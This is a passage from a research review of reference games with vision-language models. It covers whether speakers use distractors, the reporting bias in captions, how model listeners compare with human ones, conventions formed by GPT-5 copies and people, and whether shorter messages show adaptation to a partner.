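To judge how much a speaker gains from seeing the distractors, we need to know how well a caption written without them works. Kapur and colleagues partly measured this with their CLIPScore ranking, which tests how well a description picks out its photograph from 5,000. The ranking also covered captions that GPT-4o-mini wrote for one photograph at a time.

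A description is more specific if it is true of fewer images. "Small red chair" is more specific than "red chair" because it excludes red chairs that aren't small. GPT-4o-mini's captions gave their photographs an average rank of 7.9, better than the average rank from descriptions that combined five human captions.

Kapur and colleagues also repeated the ranking with smaller, randomly drawn sets of alternatives. With three alternatives, the target's average rank was 1.004, so an alternative outranked it in at most four draws per thousand. At the same rate per alternative, this would happen in fewer than three draws per thousand with two alternatives. Even with ordinary human captions of one short sentence, the target's average rank was 1.016 with three alternatives.

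A speaker that never saw the distractors could therefore score almost perfectly in a three-image game with random photographs, at least if CLIP were the listener. This makes GPT-4o's perfect scores much weaker evidence that it compared the images, even though Hakimov and colleagues used harder distractors than random ones.

Longer human captions tended to be more specific, but GPT-4o-mini's captions showed no such trend, so length alone doesn't explain the captions' success. When Kapur and colleagues told the model not to exceed 200 characters, the photographs it described ranked about ten places lower than when they asked it to be as concise as possible, even after they allowed for differences in caption length. They suggest that a fixed limit may lead the model to cut its text arbitrarily, whereas a request for concision lets it select what to keep.

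Adding many details is also risky, because a single wrong one may lead the listener to reject the target. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini falsify one detail in each of 37 accurate descriptions, and the average rank worsened from 17 to 31.

A detailed caption can rule out thousands of random photographs and still fit a distractor that closely resembles the target. *Detect, Describe, Discriminate* (2024), a benchmark by Gaur and colleagues, therefore uses pairs of very similar images. A model has to find the difference by itself and include it in a caption that fits only one of the two. Open and closed models of the time struggled when the images differed in camera angle or in an object's position, state or orientation. They did better when the scenes differed, and the closed models could also use minor objects to tell cluttered images apart. A model may compare both images and still miss a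 small change in angle, so these failures don't show that the models ignored the second image.

### What human captions leave out

Training data may explain some of the models' habits. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what seems obvious or unimportant. Given a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog, most people would write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters. Kamath and colleagues argue that, for similar reasons, captions tend to omit spatial relations, counts, negation, and what comes before or after the moment shown.

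They searched several caption collections for relevant keywords, then checked samples of 100 by hand to estimate how often the words had the intended meaning and described something visible. In LAION-2B, a huge collection from the web, they estimated that 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation and 0.1% used negation. The word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%. In COCO, whose captions came from paid annotators, the figures were 3.7% for spatial relations and 0.1% for negation.

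The pattern fits two findings from reference games. In RefOI, models tended to list colours and textures where people gave positions, and in the three-image game they hardly ever used negation. A model whose training data contains "black" far more often than "left of" might well mention colour first.

The explanation fits some models better than others. Kamath and colleagues tested understanding with multiple-choice captions. On spatial relations, where guessing would score 25%, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.6% and GPT-4o scored 91.5%. LLaVA may have lacked the knowledge to use positions well, but GPT-4o usually recognised the right relation in these simple pictures of two objects. GPT-4o's failure to mention position in RefOI therefore looks more like a problem of choosing what to say. But on negation, GPT-4o scored only 22.2%, slightly below chance. OpenAI's o1, a later model that reasons before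 answering, scored 64.7%.

Molmo-7B gives another reason to distinguish a model's ability to describe location from how often it does so. Spatial relations were also rare in the Molmo models' training data, appearing in an estimated 2.2% of examples. Yet when Wright and Suhr rewarded Molmo-7B for words that moved a listener's gaze towards the target, it came to describe targets mainly by their location. The reward changed how often the model used location words, but it must already have had some ability to use them.

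The study also leaves out comparative words such as "smaller" and "farthest", which people often need when two objects are alike. A shortage of spatial words also cannot explain why a model fails to mention colour when colour is the only difference. Captions contain plenty of colour words, so this failure has some other cause.

Kamath and colleagues also had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2 of the 100 captions used negation. When the instructions explicitly asked for it, 52 did. People can supply this information but usually see no need to. A reference game creates the need without any special instruction. So captions lack certain words and also the situation in which a listener would need them. Collecting more captions with "left of" might teach a model the phrase but not when it is useful.

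### A test with one photograph

A better test would combine the swap, the change of order and a caption written without distractors. Suppose the target is a photograph of a brown dog with a red collar and one white paw, asleep on a blue sofa. Each set of distractors matches it in all but one respect:

- In set A, the other two dogs are asleep on a lawn and on a wooden floor, so only the sofa identifies the target.
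- In set B, one of the other dogs has a green collar and one has no collar, so only the red collar does.
- In set C, the other dogs have four brown paws, so only the white paw does.

A model that sees only the target might write "a brown dog with a red collar sleeping on a blue sofa". This caption identifies the target in sets A and B. In set C it fits all three dogs, so the listener has to guess. The listener would still pick the target 78% of the time on average across the three sets, even though the model never saw the distractors.

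The test should therefore also record which details the messages contain. Three images can appear in six orders, and the model should write several messages for each. If 20% to 30% of its messages for set A mention the white paw, depending on the order, and 90% do for set C, the distractors have clearly shaped the message. If the share for set A varies between 10% and 60% with the order, and the share for set C is 40%, swapping the distractors has had no visible effect beyond that of reordering. Hakimov and colleagues observed that the wording changed with both reordering and swapping, which is compatible with either outcome.

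For the caption, the model should get the same request and length limit but see only the target. Using the same request matters because Kapur and colleagues found that changing the instruction made captions more or less specific, even though the model saw no alternatives. A listener should then read either the caption or the message and choose from the same three images. The difference between the two success rates measures how much the speaker gained by seeing the distractors.

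| Comparison | If the model only describes | If the model uses the distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Sets A, B and C | It mentions the same details in each set | It mentions the sofa more in A, the collar more in B and the paw more in C |
| Same images, new order | The wording may change as much as it does between sets | The wording may change, but the identifying detail stays |
| Message and caption in set C | Both succeed equally often | The message succeeds more often |

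On the first view, models describe without identifying, so their results should match the middle column. On the second view, the same should be true of a model that nobody has rewarded for referring, but after suitable training its results should match the right-hand column. The caption control is just as necessary after training, because a higher success rate can come from fuller captions. Wright and Suhr's most successful Molmo speaker wrote longer messages after training than before, so some of its gain may have come from extra detail unrelated to the distractors. Their tests used several objects in one photograph, so researchers could crop the picture to the target for the control. But cropping would also remove the target's position, so any advantage from location words would count as a benefit of seeing the distractors.

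The third view, that models coordinate without building common ground, makes no clear prediction for a first message. It concerns later rounds, when partners may keep using a name they have agreed on. In those rounds, a message that stays the same when the distractors change can be a sign of common ground, so the test works best before the partners have any history.

People should take the test too, because they also mention details they don't need. The rational speech acts speaker would only sometimes mention the sofa in set C, where it rules out nothing, but many people might mention it out of habit. A fair test is whether a model's messages shift as much as people's do. Suitable human data already exist for colours. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) describes 948 games of 50 rounds each, in which people described one of three colour patches.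 The designers varied how similar the patches were, so researchers can see how people's descriptions of similar colours change with the distractors.

Context can also affect wording in other ways. *SceneGram* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025) collected the names people gave the same tangram in different scenes, and found that multimodal models didn't reproduce the variety of those names. However, the context was the scene around the figure, not a set of distractors that the speaker had to rule out.

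The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *Ref-Adv* (2026) used models to write difficult referring expressions for a test of listeners. When asked for a complete expression in one step, GPT-4o often added redundant details. The researchers then had the model first find the distractor most like the target and consider what separated the two. This suggests that models can produce useful contrasts if a prompt tells them to look for differences, although the researchers also selected the best of the resulting expressions. A test of what a model does by default should leave these steps out, and a second version could include them to see how much they help.

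### Who has compared messages with captions

Andreas and Klein (2016) ran an early version of this comparison, with a literal speaker that saw only the target. Taking the distractor into account raised human listeners' accuracy by 17 points. But the gain depended on a separate listener network, so it doesn't show whether a vision-language model would use the distractors unprompted.

Kapur and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o-mini's captions identify photographs when the model writes them without seeing the alternatives, but they didn't have it describe the same photographs with the alternatives in view.

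In the conference abstract *Evaluating LLMs Through Self-Play*, Kammel, Beyer and Schlangen propose the full comparison, in which each model describes a target with the other images in view and again without them, using a version of the clembench game. Some images are simple and others more complex, and they share attributes, so a speaker has to take the other images into account. The researchers also plan to compare the models' expressions with people's and with the output of Dale and Reiter's incremental algorithm, which would show how many of the extra details people also add. The abstract gives no results.

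## Does success with a model listener carry over to people?

In Hakimov and colleagues' three-image game, the same model wrote each description and then used it to choose an image. Researchers often use a model as the listener because it is quick and cheap. But the success rate depends on the listener as well as the speaker, so a speaker can score higher or lower with a model listener than with people.

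A speaker model may look better than it is if the listener is a copy of it. If the model tends to interpret a particular tangram as a kneeling monk, the copy probably will too, so "the monk" works even if most people see a teapot. Copies can also share mistakes. If both call a turquoise patch "green", that description will succeed even though it would mislead a person.

A speaker that describes images well can still score poorly if its listener is weak. Zhao and Conwell (2025), in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, found that pairs of models succeeded in only 10% to 30% of trials, although the speakers' first descriptions appeared largely accurate. The success rate alone does not show whether the speakers or the listeners were at fault, because an accurate description can still fit several figures.

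### The same speakers with two kinds of listener

Wright and Suhr tested the same speakers with people and with a model, Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives results for some of them.

| Speaker | Success with people | Success with Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 89.0% |
| Pointing listener, success only | 86.0% | 61.9% |
| Gaze listener, any fixation | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaze listener, distance | 75.5% | 51.4% |
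| Molmo, no further training | 75.2% | 45.7% |
| Gaze listener, first hit | 73.3% | 54.2% |
| Pointing listener, first hit | 66.8% | 46.2% |

Given human expressions, Qwen picked out the target almost as often as people did, but it did much worse with Molmo's. The gap between human speakers and Molmo was therefore wider with Qwen as the listener (43 points) than with human listeners (17 points). On RefOI photographs with several objects of the target's kind, the gap was 60 points with Qwen and 22 with people. For these photographs, Qwen was more accurate than people when given the human expressions (92.9% against 84.8%).

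The two columns aren't strictly comparable. People heard only a sample of the examples and had to click on the target, while Qwen read all of them and had to draw a box that overlapped closely with the correct one. But the overlap requirement was the same for all speakers, so it cannot easily explain why Qwen did so well with human expressions and so badly with Molmo's. Length doesn't fully explain it either, because the speaker trained for success alone wrote longer expressions than Molmo and did better with Qwen. One possible cause is that many of Molmo's expressions mention the red box that marked the target in its own copy of the image, and a model may search for that box where a person can ignore the mention of it.

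The choice of listener also changed which training methods seemed to work. With Qwen as the listener, all eight trained speakers did better than the original Molmo. The first-hit reward with the gaze listener raised success by more than eight points with Qwen, but not with people. Wright and Suhr suspect that this reward counted false positives, since it credits a speaker as soon as the predicted gaze lands on the target. The gaze then stayed there in only 37% of cases. One speaker trained with the pointing listener produced a few expressions that were just coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people cannot.

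Larger differences were more consistent. People came first with both listeners, followed by the two models trained with the pointing listener, one to reach the target at the end and the other to reach it at any point. Gains with model listeners also carried over to people in *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025). Participants read descriptions of birds and chose among five species without seeing any pictures, and they were more accurate when the descriptions were written with a listener in mind. However, the researchers had picked the species that the model listeners identified most accurately, which made this result more likely.

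### GPT-5 with a copy of itself and with people

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether copies of a model understand each other in a way that people don't. It compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs in a repeated game. The researchers ran GPT-5 in October 2025 with reasoning set to low, and gave it the same instructions as the human players, plus formatting instructions for its answers.

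Each pair described the same ten tangrams over 50 turns in five blocks. Every figure was the target once per block, and the partners swapped roles after each turn. The speaker sent one description, the listener chose a figure without replying, and both then saw the target and the listener's choice. Random guessing would succeed in 10% of turns. The first experiment kept data from 109 students, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model.

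| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | Person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | Between the other two |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | About 30 |
| Descriptions that used analogies | 68% | 5% | 24% |
| Geometric descriptions | 12% | 38% | 23% |
| Descriptions that mixed the two | 13% | 57% | 52% |

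The GPT-5 copies started well below the human pairs but reached 86% in the second block and 99% by the fourth. Mixed pairs started at about the same level as the copies but improved much more slowly. A researcher who tested GPT-5 only with a copy of itself would have concluded that it ended up better at this game than people.

People also mostly used analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to list triangles, squares and their positions when it played with a copy of itself. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the descriptions into these types, so the percentages are approximate, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 68% against 5%. In some mixed games, the person proposed a short name and GPT-5 didn't use it.

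The mixed pairs' low accuracy wasn't just the result of GPT-5 being a weaker player. If the speaker and the listener each added a fixed amount to accuracy, depending on whether they were a person or GPT-5, mixed pairs would score halfway between human pairs and GPT-5 pairs, because they swap roles every turn. That would be about 69% in the first block and 96% in the last, but their actual accuracy was about 15 points lower in the first block and 26 points lower in the last. Accuracy may not add up this neatly, but the last block is hard to explain by GPT-5 being weaker, since human pairs and GPT-5 pairs both did very well in it.

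### What the copies may have shared

Jones and colleagues suggest that copies of a model share biases in how they interpret images and words, which come from their design, training and instructions. Two people also share interpretive habits, but a person and a model may share too few to build a convention on. On this account, the ability to form a convention depends on both partners together.

The copies chose the wrong figure in 44% of turns in the first block, so they did not simply understand each other from the start. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies developed real conventions during the game. If so, shared biases would have helped them learn from feedback.

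The GPT-5 listener may also have succeeded by recognising repeated text, with little need to look at the shapes. GPT-5's descriptions stayed almost the same length, and by the last block their word overlap from one block to the next was about twice that of the human pairs. After seeing the right answer for a long description, the listener could recognise nearly the same text in the next block and choose the same figure. A person cannot remember ten descriptions of more than 50 words each so easily, so this strategy would be much less useful in a mixed pair.

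This explanation is incomplete. The mixed pairs were already behind in the first block, before any figure had come up twice, so there was no earlier description to recognise. The second experiment also showed that two copies of GPT-5 can do well without long descriptions.

### Results for each role

The published accuracy figures for mixed pairs do not show how well people understood GPT-5's messages, because they combine the turns in which GPT-5 spoke with those in which it listened. An average of 70% could mean 85% when GPT-5 spoke and 55% when it listened, or the reverse.

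Jones and colleagues do separate the roles in one analysis, of whether players reused wording that had worked. In most pairings, a description was more like the previous one for the same figure if the listener had chosen correctly that time. The difference was not significant when GPT-5 described figures to people (p = 0.307). GPT-5 did build on successful wording with a copy of itself, so it was able to do this but did not do it reliably with people. This suggests a fault in how GPT-5 described figures to people, although it doesn't show how many wrong choices the fault caused.

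In the basket game, where partners kept their roles, the pairs in which GPT-5.2 listened to a person had the lowest first-round accuracy, which suggests that listening may have been a larger problem at the start. This doesn't show that the same is true of GPT-5, because the basket players could talk and, as Zeng and colleagues point out, the tangram players could not.

People also wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people, which gave the model fewer short names to adopt. And 83% of those who played with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI system, so some may have put less effort into the game.

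### A prompt for humanlike style

In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether style was the problem. They added instructions for GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. A description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by details of the head, arms and legs, and be just "leaping dancer" by the end of the game.

The experiment had 39 mixed games with the new prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 games between people. With the new prompt, descriptions in mixed games were about as long as those in human games, and 53% were analogies. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) but far below that of human pairs. Mixed pairs also reused significantly fewer words than human pairs did.

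Long descriptions cannot fully explain the gap, because it remained when the descriptions were short. People probably did not do badly just because they knew they were playing with an AI system, since 59% of those who played with the humanlike version thought it was human. GPT-5 also reused successful wording more often than unsuccessful wording, which it had not reliably done with people in the first experiment.

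The researchers adjusted the prompt over a series of games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled people's and shortened at a similar rate. With the finished prompt, the copies were concise and highly accurate, while mixed pairs were concise but much less accurate. So a change that seems to solve the problem when copies play each other may do little for a human partner.

An analogy works only if the listener sees the resemblance. "Leaping dancer" may be as short as a description a person would write, but still suggest the wrong figure to a listener who sees two dancers in the set. A prompt can change how often GPT-5 uses analogies without making it choose ones people would find obvious.

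### How well models understand people's descriptions

If models understood human descriptions as well as people do, they might be good substitutes for human listeners. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models understand descriptions from two games between people. One was the game with three colour patches, and the other used three grids of nine coloured squares each. The researchers gave each model the items and the full conversation, and asked which item the speaker meant. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

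| Listener | Colour patches | Colour grids |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 87.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0% | 45.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 80.3% | 37.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 68.4% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 62.3% | 39.9% |
| Janus-Pro-1B | 36.1% | 33.3% |

Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model listener, was close to people on patches but far behind on grids. If listeners guessed whenever they didn't understand, it understood about 81% of the patch descriptions, compared with 85% for people. On grids, it understood 50% and people understood 89%. A listener's good result on one kind of image is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another. Larger models weren't always better either, since the largest LLaVA model did much worse on patches than a LLaVA model half its size.

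Some errors came from failing to consider what else the speaker could have said. In one example, the speaker wrote "orange", which also fitted a distractor, though people would have called the distractor red in this context. All four LLaVA models chose the distractor. A listener who reasoned as in the rational speech acts model would have considered that the speaker could have said "red".

Model listeners made another kind of error with the grids. In one example, a speaker described the left grid by saying that its bottom right square was a bright purplish blue. The human listener chose correctly, but all eight models chose the grid on the right, apparently because the description contained the word "right". Across the collection, every model tended to choose whichever position the conversation mentioned. A speaker model that described the grids as people do would lose points with such a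 listener, even when a person would understand the description.

The models were at a disadvantage because they saw all three items joined into a single image and could only read the conversation, while the original listeners could ask questions. They also date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a leading commercial system. In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues gave seven other models a similar task, using recorded conversations between people matching objects, and found them poor at it (*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*). Model listeners have improved since then, but unevenly. In Wang and Rambow's 2026 tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro understood most human descriptions, while GPT-5.4 still had trouble with tangrams.

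### Tangrams with and without earlier rounds

A listener's score on tangrams can depend heavily on what it has already read. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Kimi VL) on transcripts of ten human games with twelve figures. For each description, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct figure, which would average 8.3% by guessing.

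The models did only slightly better than guessing when they saw no earlier rounds. Their accuracy rose to about 80% when they saw the earlier rounds of the same game, but reached only 30% to 50% with rounds from other games. Accuracy was also low when the researchers removed all earlier turns about the current target and kept the rest of the same game. The models therefore needed to see how the same players had described the same figure.

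People who had not taken part in the games read the same transcripts. They started out much better than the models but improved less. However, the models had more help, because the researchers told them the right figure for every earlier turn, while people learned only whether their own choice had been right. After a wrong choice, people were right about half the time when the same figure came up again. Most of the models did better than that, as one would expect since they had been told the answer.

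Tan and colleagues also removed the pictures. All four models fell to roughly chance level in the first round, but they could still improve by matching new descriptions to earlier ones. Llama 3.2 did better without the pictures in most conditions. These results support the suspicion that copies of GPT-5 could have done well by recognising repeated text. They also mean that a message that describes the figure badly may still score highly when the model listener has access to the history.

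The models and the human readers often had trouble with different descriptions. When they read the games in the original order, the correlation between a model's accuracy on each turn and people's was between 0.10 and 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. Relative to people, models did especially badly on descriptions that mentioned body parts, such as "leg" and "arm", and better on those that mentioned "triangle" and "square". A tangram speaker that favours geometric words could therefore do well with these model listeners for reasons that wouldn't help people.

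Model listeners also vary widely in accuracy. *TRACE* tested six models that match images with text, including CLIP and SigLIP, on people's first descriptions of tangrams. The weakest chose the right figure about 15% of the time and the best 39%, compared with 77% to 80% for the original human listeners. Telling CLIP that the pictures were tangram silhouettes lowered its accuracy by five or six percentage points. The score for a set of descriptions can therefore depend on the choice of model and the wording of its prompt.

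### Good judges and poor speakers

A model's skill as a listener may not show how well it speaks. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 language models on related abilities, using text alone. Each model had to produce suitable language in one condition and judge whether given language was suitable in the other. Many were better at judging suitable language than at producing it.

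One task used questions that assume something false, such as how old the current king of France is. A good answer corrects the assumption. On one set of these questions, Mistral-7B did this in only 2% of its own answers, but it correctly judged more than 30% of the answers it was shown. In another task, the models had to choose between phrases such as "the sun" and "a sun", or judge whether a sentence had used the right one. Qwen-3-14B was 56 points more accurate at judging than at choosing.

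The strongest models were exceptions to this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right phrase, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when they judged other sentences. On a third task, about logical conclusions, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles.

Judging an item correctly did not reliably predict success as a speaker on the same item. GPT-4o produced the right phrase for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of those it had judged wrongly. But on one set of questions with false assumptions, it answered well in 97% of the cases it had judged correctly and in 3% of the others.

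Some poor results had little to do with language. In the logic task, only about 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments followed the required format, so its very low score is almost no evidence of how well it reasons. A reference game can have the same problem if a model listener names the right image in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise.

These tasks are quite different from reference games, where the listener chooses an item instead of rating the message. But they weaken the assumption that a model able to recognise good communication will also produce it. It is just as risky to assume the reverse, since GPT-5.2 was better at describing baskets to people than at understanding people's descriptions of them.

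### What a scoring procedure needs

Testing whether people understand a model's messages ultimately requires human listeners, but it need not be expensive. Wright and Suhr paid $2 for a session of up to 40 trials, five of which were checks with human-written expressions. At that rate, showing 800 messages to three listeners each would take about 70 full sessions and cost roughly $140, before bonuses, fees and discarded sessions. If listeners succeeded 75% of the time, the margin of error from sampling 800 messages would be about three percentage points either way, compared with about six for 200 messages.

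Training a speaker can take tens of thousands of messages, so model listeners will remain useful for training. Researchers should first check them against people on messages written by models, not only on messages written by humans. Qwen2.5-VL would have passed a check that used only human expressions, and would then have underrated Molmo by almost 30 points. The check should also compare individual messages, since two listeners can have the same average and fail on different ones. On RefOI, a model listener agreed with people in 67% of cases on average.

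Using several model listeners makes a result depend less on the quirks of any one. At least one should come from a different developer than the speaker, since GPT-5.2 did worse in the basket game with other companies' models than with a copy of itself. None of the listeners used for scoring should have been used in the speaker's training. But agreement among models cannot replace a test with people, because eight models chose the same wrong colour grid when the human listener chose the right one.

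The results should also be separate for each pairing and each role, as they were for the 89 pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested.

| Speaker | Listener | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | How well people do under the same rules |
| Model | Person | How well people understand the model |
| Person | Model | How well the model understands people |
| Model | Copy of the model | How well copies understand each other |
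| Model | Different model | Whether the messages work beyond copies |

If a model succeeds in 95% of trials with a copy of itself as the listener, 70% with people and 65% with a different model, its messages probably depend on something the copies share. If it succeeds in 50% of trials with a copy and 85% with people, the copy is a poor listener and the messages are better than the copy's score suggests. Results from a repeated game should include separate figures for the first round, because a model listener can recognise the wording of later messages without understanding what they describe.

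## Does a shorter message show adaptation to a partner?

When messages get shorter over a repeated game, researchers often take it as a sign that the speaker is adapting to the listener. There is good evidence for this in people. But models may use shorter messages or matching words without learning anything about their partner. A model may write shorter messages because it was prompted to, and two copies of a model may use the same words because each would have used them anyway.

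### Why people's messages get shorter

*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews several experiments. In one, by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, speakers played six rounds with one listener and then six with a new one. Their descriptions became long again when the listener changed, then shortened over the next six rounds. In another, Hupet and Chantraine (1992) had people repeatedly describe the same items for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later. These descriptions did not get shorter, and some got longer, so practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. Copying doesn't explain it either, because partners who only repeated each other's words could just as well settle on a long description.

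Hawkins, Franke and colleagues explain the shortening by extending the rational speech acts model to a speaker who is unsure what words mean to this particular listener. Suppose there are two objects, and the speaker thinks each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the other object. One word alone would mislead the listener 45% of the time, but if the speaker says both, they would both point to the wrong object only about 20% of the time. In about half of cases the two words would conflict and the listener would learn nothing, which is still better than being misled, so the longer message is worth the effort at first. After the listener makes a few correct choices, the speaker is confident about each word, so the second adds almost nothing and the speaker drops it to save effort.

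This explanation needs both learning and a penalty for each word. Hawkins and colleagues also ran the model without the penalty, for a speaker that forgets nothing and always picks the best message. The long message and the two short ones became equally good, so the speaker used each a third of the time. Without the penalty, a speaker could learn a lot about a partner and still have no reason to prefer a short message.

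### Five models in 2024

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) ran an early test of whether vision-language models shorten their messages. They tested GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus, LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS. Each game had four similar photographs, and each photograph was the target six times. When a model was the speaker, GPT-4 was the listener. They compared the models with recordings of 54 games between people.

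The speakers received one of four prompts:

- The standard prompt gave only the rules of the game.
- The Gricean prompt also asked for enough information to identify the image and no more, and told the model to consider how the listener's needs might change.
- The explicit prompt told the model to make its messages shorter and shorter as the game went on.
- The last prompt added that the model should reuse words from its earlier messages and, once a message could get no shorter, keep it.

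With the standard prompt, no model became more efficient. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds, while LLaVA and IDEFICS mostly repeated their first message for each image. The Gricean prompt led GPT-4 and Claude to shorten their messages, though GPT-4 shortened its messages much less than people did. With the explicit prompt, Gemini shortened its messages too.

However, the shorter messages kept changing. For one photograph, a person wrote "dirty truck" in each of the last three rounds, while GPT-4, with the explicit prompt, went from "bridge construction" to "overpass work" to "concrete mixer". The listener has to work out which image is meant each time. Only the fourth prompt made GPT-4, Gemini and Claude both brief and consistent, and Hua and Artzi warn that such specific instructions would not carry over to other tasks.

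Consistent wording can also come from a tendency to repeat earlier messages. Hua and Artzi made a second version of each of the 54 human games, in which the speaker repeated the first-round messages throughout. IDEFICS and LLaVA assigned a higher probability to the repetitive version than to the original in all 54 cases. Their consistent wording in the speaker tests is therefore poor evidence that they had agreed on wording with the listener.

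The models did better as listeners. GPT-4 read recorded human messages, which became shorter over the game. When it couldn't see the earlier rounds, its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the sixth. When it could see them and the images kept the same labels throughout, it reached 100%, as did Claude. The constant labels made this easier, since a model could learn that "dirty truck" went with label B without looking at the picture. The models improved over the game even when black squares replaced the pictures. But GPT-4 also used the pictures when it had them. When Hua and Artzi secretly swapped the pictures in the last round, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 27.3%, about chance.

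The models of 2024 could follow a partner's shortened messages but did not shorten their own unless instructed to. Hua and Artzi attribute this to models not perceiving the effort of communicating, which leaves them no inherent reason to reduce it. The experiments by Vaduguru and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues, which trained models to prefer brevity, fit this explanation.

### An implicit and an explicit request for brevity

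By 2026, two studies of newer models seemed to disagree. In the January basket experiment, GPT-5.2 pairs stayed wordy and became less accurate, while Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs became concise and highly accurate when prompted to write like people. In June, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the prompts explained the difference. They ran 40 sessions with the baskets, ten for each combination of model (GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5) and prompt. In each session, two copies of the same model completed five rounds.

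The implicit prompt, based on the one from January, instructed the speaker to "be concise but informative" and to favour short turns. It did not mention shortening descriptions from round to round or reusing words. The explicit prompt, adapted from Jones and colleagues, included instructions to do both. It required descriptions to be "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE", with only one or two words in later rounds.

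With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs wrote an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs wrote 710, with only modest reductions over the game. The explicit prompt cut these averages by 63% and 76%, to roughly 465 and 173 words. GPT-5.5's referring expressions fell from 58.8 words in the first round to 32.7 in the fifth. By then, their wording overlapped completely with that of the previous round, and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy in the fifth round was 92.5%.

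The first round suggests that most of the brevity came from the instruction, although the figures resemble a conceptual pact forming. The partners used 58.8 words for twelve baskets, or about five per basket, before they had any shared history. In January, pairs of GPT-5.2 had used about 37 per basket in their first round, though the models and set-ups differ. The later fall from about five words per basket to under three also matches the prompt's instructions.

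GPT-5.5 produced labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", which the listener repeated. In some less accurate sessions, the speaker settled on a label that was too vague for a crowded set, such as "dark round basket", so a stable label isn't necessarily a good one. The researchers also warn that starting with very short descriptions could hurt a partner who sees the object differently, a risk that copies of one model may largely avoid. Jones and colleagues' results with people support this concern. Their humanlike prompt made GPT-5 brief, but pairs of a person and the model were still far less accurate than human pairs.

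### What else the prompts changed

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their two prompts differ in the instruction to shorten and also in output format, in the reasoning each model must write before its message, and in how the partners should interact. They therefore claim only that the short messages under the explicit prompt reflect compliance and that the implicit prompt does not produce such brevity. To isolate the instruction's effect, they would need another condition that changes only the instruction.

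The implicit prompt included instructions for the speaker to encourage the listener to confirm each choice, and for the listener to explain which features it was using. Some of the 1,251 words therefore came from following those instructions. The referring expressions are better evidence of whether the speaker adapted than the word count is, and GPT-5.5 kept writing full captions under this prompt.

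The explicit prompt also gave the speaker a reason to be brief. It stated that the partner was waiting and that each character took half a second to send. At that rate, "rect picnic" takes 5.5 seconds to arrive and a 100-character description takes 50. In the rational speech acts model, this delay is a cost, so the prompt introduced a cost as well as an order. GPT-5.5 might have shortened its messages because of the delay alone, which would be closer to what people do, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

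### Accuracy with the earlier pictures in view

In January, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only the text of earlier rounds. The June set-up also included a picture from each earlier round, with right placements marked in green and wrong ones in red.

Accuracy stayed high with both prompts. Even GPT-5.2's score of 92.5% in the fifth round with the explicit prompt was well above the 76.6% its pairs reached in the fourth round in January. This suggests that the set-up caused much of the earlier decline and that a lack of common ground was not the main cause.

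The restored pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also corrected the instructions and gave the listener a clearer view of its own choices. The steepest decline in January was with human listeners, and the June experiment included no human listeners, so it is unclear how much of that decline the new set-up would prevent.

### Joining rounds from pairs who never met

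Shared wording needs a different check, because two speakers describing the same figure will use some of the same words even if they have never talked to each other. Wang and colleagues built such a check in June 2026, comparing 45 pairs of GPT-5 players with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a spoken tangram game. Both players saw a board of 20 coloured pieces, and they swapped roles after each correct guess. GPT-5 could not click on a piece, so each piece carried a two-letter tag that the players were not allowed to mention when describing it.

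People shortened their descriptions of a piece from an average of 29.0 words at its first mention to 15.3 at its second. GPT-5's descriptions hardly changed, going from 71.7 words to 69.1.

The check uses artificial pairs, which combine rounds from two real pairs that never met:

1. Take a round from one real pair, in which the players discuss a certain tangram.
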